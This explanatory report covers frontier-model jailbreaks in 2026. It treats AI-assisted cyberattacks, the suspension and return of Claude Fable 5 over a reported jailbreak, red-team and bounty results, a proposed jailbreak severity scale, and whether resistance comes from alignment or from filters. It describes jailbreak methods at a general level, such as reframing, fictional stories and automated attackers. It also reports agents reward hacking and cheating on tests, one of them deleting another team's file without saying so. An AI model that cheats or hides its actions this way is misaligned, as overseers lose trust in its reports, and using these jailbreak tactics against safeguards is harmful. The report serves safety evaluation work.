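| Model | Gains the ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model | January | Strong |
| Competing closed model | March | Weak |
| Open-weight model | July | Removable |

If defenders learn of the ability in January, they have two months before attackers can easily use it. If the competitor adopted strong safeguards, defenders would have six months. Strengthening the leading model further would not give them more time, provided its safeguards already hold. One weakly protected model can therefore cancel most of the benefit of another company's work, which is the best argument for a common minimum standard.

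The value of a few months depends on the threat. Software companies can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Preparing for a new biological threat may require vaccines, better detection or stricter checks on laboratory suppliers, which are hard to put in place within six months.

### How attackers got access in late 2026

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. Security professionals originally built these tools for red-teaming. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributes the attacks' low cost largely to these frameworks "combined with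 cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

Open models and resold access get around different safeguards. With an open model, the attacker can remove all of them. With resold access, someone else buys access to a hosted model and passes the attacker's requests along. The developer's classifiers still check each request, so the attacker may still need a jailbreak. However, the developer does not know who is making the requests, and a ban closes the reseller's account without identifying the attacker. If the reseller spreads requests over many accounts, the developer is also less likely to notice that several harmless-looking requests belong to the same attack.

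The NCSC's account confirms that attackers use models outside the developers' control, but it doesn't show that strong safeguards led them to do so. They may prefer open models simply because these models are cheap and run without limits.

The agency also found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. The AI agents searched more thoroughly than people do, learned from failures immediately and worked faster, but they used tools that a typical attacker could already obtain. This could be because safeguards were keeping the hacking abilities of models like GPT-6 Astra out of attackers' hands, or because attackers didn't need such abilities when so many organizations leave familiar weaknesses unfixed.

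In either case, better safeguards on the leading models would do little to stop attacks that cheaper models can already carry out. The NCSC considers nearly all the attacks it has seen preventable through standard security practice. It adds that the current frameworks are easy to detect, though future ones may be built for stealth. Much of an adaptation buffer's value for cybersecurity therefore depends on whether organizations use it to fix weaknesses they already know about.

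## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was released in 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later to comply with a US government order, and restored it on 1 July. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

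A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given any customer abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for selected defenders, because Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 with its safeguards off produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers Fable 5's blocked requests. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack a small, poorly secured company network once it had a foothold inside.

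### The tests before release

Anthropic aimed for its cyber safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though it did not expect them to be unbreakable. To test this, it wrote realistic hacking tasks, such as building ransomware or taking over a target system. It chose tasks that the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that failures could be attributed to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Most outside testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, and a few attacked Fable 5.

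| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, partial success on agent tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
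| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single cyber requests |

The public bounty is weaker evidence than it looks, even though it has the largest numbers in the table. By the same calculation as for the earlier bounties, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak rules out only rates above about one per 330 hours. The average attempt took an estimated 36 seconds of effort, so few people can have worked through long hacking tasks. Participants also could not heavily automate their attacks, because they had no programming interface to the model, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. A real attacker may be able to do both. The two jailbreaks that succeeded involved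 simpler tasks that resemble legitimate security work, and each needed its own reframing of the question.

The private contest tested the real product but attracted far fewer attempts, partly because Anthropic required participants to verify their identities. It was so difficult that Anthropic began paying people by the hour to keep them interested.

AISI made more progress in a few days than the bounty participants did in 1,000 hours. Within hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, the team extended it to agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. The jailbreak sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI was still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched.

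Whether AISI had already found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic reserves the term for a method that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and AISI's did not reliably complete the long ones. FAR.AI's threshold applies to answers to short exchanges. AISI's first jailbreak might have met that threshold, but AISI published no success rate that would settle it. CNAS reports that AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April. This does not establish that Fable 5 was harder to break, because AISI had cautioned that its time on Fable 5 was not comparable with its other tests.

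Trajectory Labs came closest to showing how useful a narrow jailbreak could be. It got Opus 4.8, with its safeguards in place, to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, but this took custom software, repeated attempts and five days to adapt an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards. The lab then spent roughly five more days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that AISI had reported in February, which gradually improves an attack using only the system's visible responses. This produced some answers to single questions and a little progress on agent tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

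Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The attacker could take up to 400 turns against the target, break a task into smaller pieces and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its ordinary safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. Because the attacker and tasks were the same, this is a large improvement in resistance. The test does not show how a more capable attacker would do, or how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from its new filters.

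### Pliny's claim and the first outside counts

Days after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny published screenshots of answers on subjects including explosives, and what Pliny said were the model's hidden instructions. The methods reportedly included unusual characters and fictional stories, both of which jailbreakers had used in earlier years.

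Anthropic replied that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had only got the model to continue when it would otherwise have declined, without defeating the separate classifiers.

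That distinction is reasonable, because a model can drop its own refusal while the classifiers correctly allow an answer that contains nothing dangerous. But it does not settle the case. FAR.AI found that summer that Fable 5's system blocked every plain request in FAR.AI's explosives test set before the model began to reply. If the same filters were running in June, a detailed and harmful answer about explosives would have had to get past at least one of them. The dispute therefore depends on how useful the answers in the screenshots were, which is hard to judge from screenshots. Even if Pliny was right about explosives, that would not show that the same method worked for hacking or biology.

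*Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, described Fable 5 as the "supposed safe version" of Mythos and dismissed its protection against cyberattacks as having lasted only days. The post did not distinguish between narrow and universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had promised that a universal jailbreak would be hard to find, but it had not promised that nobody would ever get past a filter.

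0DIN, which runs a bounty program for flaws in AI systems, provided a more useful outside measurement. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks 0DIN already knew about worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The corresponding counts were 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. By these figures, Fable 5 resisted old attacks far better than its predecessors but still had many vulnerabilities. The suspension cut 0DIN's testing short, so 11 is a minimum and the real improvement may be smaller than the counts suggest.

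### The directive of 12 June

Pliny's posts and the Amazon report were separate findings, and Anthropic attributes the government's action to the Amazon report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

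The government made little of its reasoning public. According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model down. The administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner", which describes the source's reliability but does not indicate how much an attacker could have gained.

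Anthropic contested the finding the same day. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". As the company understood it, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find without a jailbreak.

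After more than two weeks of review with Amazon and the government, Anthropic gave a fuller account than in its first statement, adding that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the results on other models, several found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, including the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

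### Was the finding narrow?

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report did little harm, because an attacker could have gotten the same results from a cheaper model with weaker safeguards. But the comparison covers only the outputs in the report. Asking a model to fix the flaws in a piece of code might reveal only simple bugs in one project and a serious, unknown flaw in another. Testers would have to try the same method on code containing vulnerabilities that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it has not described such a test in its public accounts of the incident.

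In its own tests before release, Anthropic had deliberately used tasks that older models could complete, and it counted any success as a jailbreak. This is a sensible way to test whether safeguards hold, but measuring how much an attacker gains requires harder tasks. Amazon had found a real gap in the safeguards, even if it lay within Anthropic's safety margin for probably harmless requests. However, Anthropic's evidence suggests that the gap would give an attacker almost no advantage.

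Anthropic also argued that requiring every company to recall a product over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It was right that no company could have met such a standard, since testers had found at least narrow weaknesses in every leading system they examined closely. The government could answer that Fable 5 deserved a stricter standard because its safeguards restricted access to a more dangerous capability. That argument would have been stronger if officials had published evidence that the jailbreak gave access to that capability.

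CNAS criticized the lack of a settled way to judge the severity of the jailbreak, without taking a side on the severity itself. Ben Hayum, who wrote the analysis, wanted CAISI (the government's AI testing center) and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on other companies' models before choosing a response, which could range from a simple fix to identity checks or a full withdrawal. Most of the June dispute was about facts that this process would have established, and Anthropic established its version of them in only about two weeks.

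Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### How Fable 5 came back

The government let a group of US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day with the new classifier Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so its agreement carries some weight, although this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

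The classifier's success rate of more than 99% applies only to Amazon's technique. OpenAI's patches against role-play prompts showed in 2023 that blocking a known attack is a poor predictor of how well a system will resist the next one.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to share significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a HackerOne program where researchers could report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

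### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting one for cyber misuse, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than existing tools allow |
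| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique |

The sum of the four scores gives a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is informational. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

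One of Anthropic's published examples uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find Log4Shell, they gain nothing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The capability score is therefore zero, and scoring ends at CJS-0 even if the jailbreak is a single sentence that anyone can copy.

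In Anthropic's example, no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021. The same model behavior would have been a large capability gain at that time, and the reviewers would have gone on to score the other three axes. A technique that found only this one vulnerability would get zero for breadth. The reviewers could still raise the final level, because the draft lists an unknown critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

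At the other extreme, Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards &amp; rates jailbreaks*, gives an example of what Anthropic rates CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack. DAN did something similar to ChatGPT in 2023, but models then were far less capable of giving dangerous help.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the finding would score CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. A reviewer who suspected that the technique would also reveal harder vulnerabilities might score it much higher. Using the scale would not have ended the June dispute on its own, but it would have made clear to both sides that they needed to test whether the technique could reveal such vulnerabilities.

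Because the scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, including other public AI models, each weakly protected model lowers the score of a jailbreak on every other model with the same ability. If three companies sold equally capable models that anyone could jailbreak, each jailbreak would score zero because the other two models were available, even though the public faced a serious threat. The scale suits a company deciding which of its own jailbreaks to fix first, but a government also needs to know the total danger.

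CNAS proposed a different set of axes in the week before Anthropic proposed its own. Three of them correspond closely to breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works on one question, across a conversation or through a long task the model performs as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, but AISI's test of Fable 5 shows why one would be useful. AISI's jailbreak got answers to single questions within hours but still did not work reliably on long agent tasks days later, and an attacker would gain far more from the long tasks.

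Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes a related criticism, based on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modeled its scale. A CVSS score describes a software flaw in isolation, ignoring whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected machine does. Organizations that relied on the score alone often fixed the wrong things first, and a US government directive has since stopped federal agencies from using it that way. Scoring jailbreaks in isolation has the same problem, because a jailbreak that works on a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same one on an agent with access to a power company's systems.

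The newsletter also argues that AI companies should not maintain the scale by which others will judge their products. It favors moving the work to an independent body, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the outcome, but the AI companies do have a conflict of interest. In June, for example, the same company made the model, tested the jailbreak and announced that it was minor.

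Nobody in this debate expected jailbreaks to disappear. Resilient Cyber cites a proof published that June by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every possible adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how long it takes to find a prompt that works, which is what matters for Anthropic's strategy of making universal jailbreaks hard to find and catching the attackers who find them.

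### From July to December

In July, Pliny went much further, claiming to have a universal method that worked on every leading company's flagship model. Pliny's record makes the claim more credible than it would be from a stranger, but Pliny withheld the method, so outsiders could not test how many requests it unlocked, how accurate the answers were or whether the developers had already blocked it. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the claim by early December. There can be good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but confidential testing by AISI or CAISI could have answered these questions without releasing the prompt.

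FAR.AI tried known techniques on Fable 5 that summer and did not find a universal jailbreak. This does not refute Pliny's claim, which was about a new method.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. In its system card, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is a more modest claim than its June statement that testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Critical is the top level of the new scale, so the claim does not rule out jailbreaks of high or medium severity. It may also be more useful, because a critical rating takes account of the harm an attacker could do. The two statements use different criteria, so they do not show whether Fable 5.1 was easier or harder to break than Fable 5.

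In Franco's tests, persuasive prompts worked more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. These were narrow jailbreaks, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's statement.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, again with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology that its twin, Mythos 5.2, lacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the company had expanded the programs through which vetted security and life-science organizations can apply for Mythos. When legitimate specialists have another way to get access, a company can set its filters to block more aggressively. Neither FAR.AI's July report nor Franco's study covers Fable 5.2, so their findings cannot show whether its resistance has improved.

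Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as the sequel to one from September in which Amodei had called for slower AI development.

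Amodei also delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Delaying training gives researchers more time before a more capable model exists, while pausing general release keeps such a model, if one exists, from the public until the filters are good enough.

The pause is compatible with what Anthropic said in June, when it objected to the recall of a model whose safeguards it considered strong, over a jailbreak it considered trivial. In November it was deciding about future models, which will presumably be better at hacking and so need stronger filters. Still, the pause is a notable admission from a company that had doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards before Fable 5. In June, Anthropic launched with filters that blocked a great deal of harmless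 work because it did not want to wait for better ones, but by the end of November it had decided to wait.

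## Does resistance come from better-aligned models or from added safeguards?

In November 2026, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models and made further releases conditional on better filters. That choice fits the engineering hypothesis, but a company's priorities don't prove what makes its models hard to jailbreak. The three hypotheses lead to different predictions, which existing tests can partly check.

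| Hypothesis | With filters removed | In subjects without dedicated safeguards | Against adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Resistance rises as models behave better | Resistance rises there too | Attacks get harder in every subject |
| Engineering | Resistance rises only if the developer trained the model against jailbreaks | Resistance stays low | Attacks get harder only where developers invest |
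| Lag | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Attackers keep winning at little cost |

Testing a model with its filters removed doesn't fully separate better alignment from added safeguards, because targeted training also changes the model itself. If a developer trains a model on thousands of known jailbreaks, the added resistance will remain without any filter, even though it comes from a safeguard and not from better alignment. Testing the model on topics that have no dedicated safeguards separates the two more clearly.

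The evidence so far mostly suggests that resistance comes from added safeguards, since it is stronger in some subjects than in others. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 resisted universal jailbreaks better than its predecessor in biology but in no other subject. Davies and his team needed about five hours to break one model's biology safeguards and ten minutes to break its safeguards against other harmful requests. Filters can also produce large gains on their own. Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 86% to 4.4% without any change to the model itself.

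GPT-5.6 Sol is a possible exception. It withstood FAR.AI's attacks even in subjects where OpenAI's early filter blocked few plain requests, though a later filter may have helped.

### Do more capable models resist better?

The UK AI Security Institute tested the early hope that smarter models would recognize tricks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with how often attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest succeeded against them. The relationship was weak, with an R² of 0.097.

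R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Here it is 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. If models' attack success rates typically differed from the average by 10 percentage points, predictions based on GPQA scores would still typically be off by about 9.5 points.

The correlation is about 0.31 (the square root of R²), with more capable models showing more resistance. Davies, who presented the same data, said they "tend to be a bit better". He contrasted this slight trend with a fortyfold rise between two systems in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them, which he credits to targeted investment.

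The figure's three decimal places also overstate its precision. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper about the contest, replayed selected attacks on 19 models. If AISI's comparison covers the same 19, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. The selected attacks included some that had already succeeded against particular models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

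Some individual comparisons support AISI's conclusion. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed substantially in resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its resistance did not improve in proportion. Newer models were generally not much more resistant than older ones.

More recent data also show a weak link between capability and security. In July 2026, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, reported that the latest flagship models had average capability scores between roughly 38% and 53%, while their security scores ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 (F5 Labs, 2026). GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 in capability but scored only 47 for security. If capability were the main cause of security, models with such similar capability would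 not differ so much in security.

None of this refutes the alignment hypothesis, because a more capable model is not necessarily better aligned. AISI's result counts against the idea that models automatically become more resistant as they become more capable. To test the alignment hypothesis, researchers need to compare resistance with some measure of how well models behave.

### Anthropic's test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

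Anthropic's automated red-teaming seems to offer a more direct comparison. One program tried to get several Claude models to complete hacking tasks, and it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

Anthropic changed the model and the filters at the same time. Separating their effects would take four results, and Anthropic has published only two.

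| | Opus 4.8 | The model behind Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| With Opus 4.8's filters | 56.6% | Not published |
| With Fable 5's filters | Not published | 5.4% |

Other tests suggest what the missing results might be. The public bounty on Opus 4.8, run with filters very similar to Fable 5's, produced only two narrow jailbreaks, so the new filters evidently made the older model hard to break too. When Anthropic turned off the safeguards in a test environment, the model behind Fable 5 usually wrote working Firefox exploits. Since the model itself usually complied, the filters probably account for most of the difference between 56.6% and 5.4%.

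The test may also overstate how well the filters work. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers partly on attacks from internal automated red-teamers, and it developed the attacker in this test as part of the same effort to improve them. The classifiers may have learned to recognize this attacker's methods, so an unfamiliar attacker could do better. The tasks were also mostly simple, and Anthropic says some involved nothing harder than encrypting files on a remote server.

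### Teaching models to reason about safety

The strongest argument that resistance comes from the models themselves starts with deliberative alignment, a training method OpenAI published in December 2024. Earlier refusal training mostly showed a model examples of good and bad answers and left it to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches a reasoning model the written safety policy and trains it to apply that policy before answering.

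The training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a model the policy and a request, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model selects the examples that apply the policy well. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains on those examples, so the model learns to recall the policy on its own. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a grader with access to the policy judges good. OpenAI reported that this made its o1 model harder to jailbreak and reduced unnecessary refusals.

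Having a model reason about policy could address mismatched generalization, which Wei and colleagues blamed for the success of encoded requests. The model can decode such a request, identify that it concerns a weapon, and apply the same rule as it would to plain English. This reasoning should help less when the request gives no sign of harmful intent.

Whether this method counts as alignment or engineering depends partly on how those terms are defined. OpenAI designed it to improve safety, and AISI lists it alongside Anthropic's classifiers among the safeguard layers that preceded recent progress. But the resistance is part of the model and could extend to requests that the developer did not anticipate.

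Reasoning does not help reliably without such training. More computation improved resistance in some of OpenAI's experiments, but in the 2025 agent contest, turning on reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally, and longer reasoning made almost no difference for o3-mini. Some contestants wrote text that imitated a model's private reasoning, so that the model would treat a forbidden request as already approved.

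### What happens with the filters off?

In Anthropic's tests of four recent Claude models, newer models did no better without outside filters, though they should have if alignment drives resistance. The table covers plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and long conversations about suicide and self-harm, all without the instructions Anthropic normally adds in its own app. Mythos 5 is the model behind Fable 5, without the added filters.

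| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Appropriate responses in self-harm conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.7% | 74% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.5% | 61% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 54% |

The first test leaves little room for improvement, since every model scored above 95%. The second has margins of error of up to 14 percentage points either way and measures care for a vulnerable user more than resistance to misuse. Still, it covers a subject outside Fable 5's new classifiers, and the newest model did no better than the others. Fable 5 scored 58% on its training alone and 96% when Anthropic added its usual app instructions, which are a change outside the model.

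Neither test used jailbreaks, so a model could score the same as its predecessor and still be harder to trick. Anthropic's reviewers saw one promising sign of this in Mythos 5. A simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as an unrelated technical question. The model refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced. A filter that scores one exchange at a time would have difficulty detecting this pattern, but a few good conversations don't show how often the model would succeed.

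FAR.AI's tests of persuasion offer better evidence of change across generations. The researchers asked models, without any jailbreak, to persuade simulated users on topics such as radicalization. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, an update from FAR.AI, reports that many models complied. After FAR.AI told the developers, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor.

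The results for GPT and Claude fit the alignment hypothesis, since few developers are likely to have built special filters against extremist persuasion. But the first improvements followed a report on the problem, so the developers may have trained against it specifically. Google's results support that reading, because its improvement in one generation did not carry over to the next, as one would expect if Google had fixed a particular behavior without changing the model's general disposition.

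The biosecurity organization SecureBio found a similar reversal at OpenAI when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers turned off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under similar conditions. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request on this task, even without the classifiers.

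The model's own resistance on this task had therefore fallen between generations, and OpenAI restored it with what looks like a targeted fix. Ordinary users would not have noticed, because every version with full safeguards refused. This was one narrow task, tested without jailbreaks, but it clearly shows that a newer model can be less resistant than its predecessor until someone works on it.

Prompt-injection results give the alignment hypothesis more support, because these attacks test whether a model can tell its user's instructions from an attacker's. Claude Opus 5 was Anthropic's most aligned model to date on the company's automated behavioral audit, and the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. But alignment and resistance do not always rise together. Mythos 5 had earlier achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection test, though its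 alignment was only about level with Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. Anthropic's audit also counts cooperation with misuse as misaligned behavior, so some link between alignment and resistance scores is built in.

By September, Anthropic had strengthened its filters but become less confident in its models' behavior. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that release, notes that the company raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" while widening the classifiers' safety margin. Anthropic attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5 on the automated audit, so the new rating does not show that the model behaved worse.

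### Do models that cheat less also resist jailbreaks better?

Cheating is a useful measure of alignment because it can happen without an attacker. In reward hacking, an AI agent finds a way to get credit for a task without doing it properly. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

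Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes tests for cheating on 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that the seven models that cheated least were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Frequent cheating may therefore indicate wider misalignment.

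The next table compares one recent model from each developer with that developer's result on FAR.AI's leaderboard in July.

| Developer | Universal jailbreaks found by random search | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5: 63 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

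The four developers rank in the same order in both tests, apart from the tie at the top of the leaderboard. This is weak evidence, because with so few developers a random order of cheating results would match the leaderboard this well about 8% of the time (two of the 24 possible orders). The match also depends on which Google model we choose. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and using it would put Google below SpaceXAI.

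The two tests also used different versions of the models, released months apart. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested for both cheating and jailbreaks, and its results do not fit the pattern. They show that a model can resist common jailbreaks very well and still break the rules of its own tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks in July. That same month, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that it tried to cheat in 12.6% of cybersecurity test runs. Forkast reports that METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had previously tested.

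AISI's results for earlier OpenAI models show no clear improvement in cheating either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs, and if the other models had about as many, differences this small could easily be chance. OpenAI was adding safeguards over this period, so its defenses against misuse could improve while its models kept cheating about as often.

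These rates are not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, because AISI used difficult hacking challenges and Gray Swan used ordinary tasks. OpenAI may have greatly reduced cheating during the autumn, but the two tests cannot show by how much.

Gray Swan's tracker allows a fairer comparison for three November releases because it tested the same versions for both cheating and jailbreaks. The jailbreak columns give the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

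| Model | Chemical jailbreaks | Biological jailbreaks | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models are in the same order in all three columns, but if we treat the two jailbreak tests as a single measure, this would happen by chance one time in six. Two of the models also come from the same developer and presumably share much of their training and many of their filters.

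Even a strong correlation across developers would not show that alignment causes resistance. A company with a large safety team can both train its models not to cheat and build good classifiers, and it will then do well on both tests even if neither effort helps the other. To test whether alignment itself helps, researchers could train two versions of one model, one of them specifically not to cheat, and attack both without filters. If the version that cheats less also resisted jailbreaks better, that would be good evidence that alignment contributes to resistance.

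### Are defenders falling behind?

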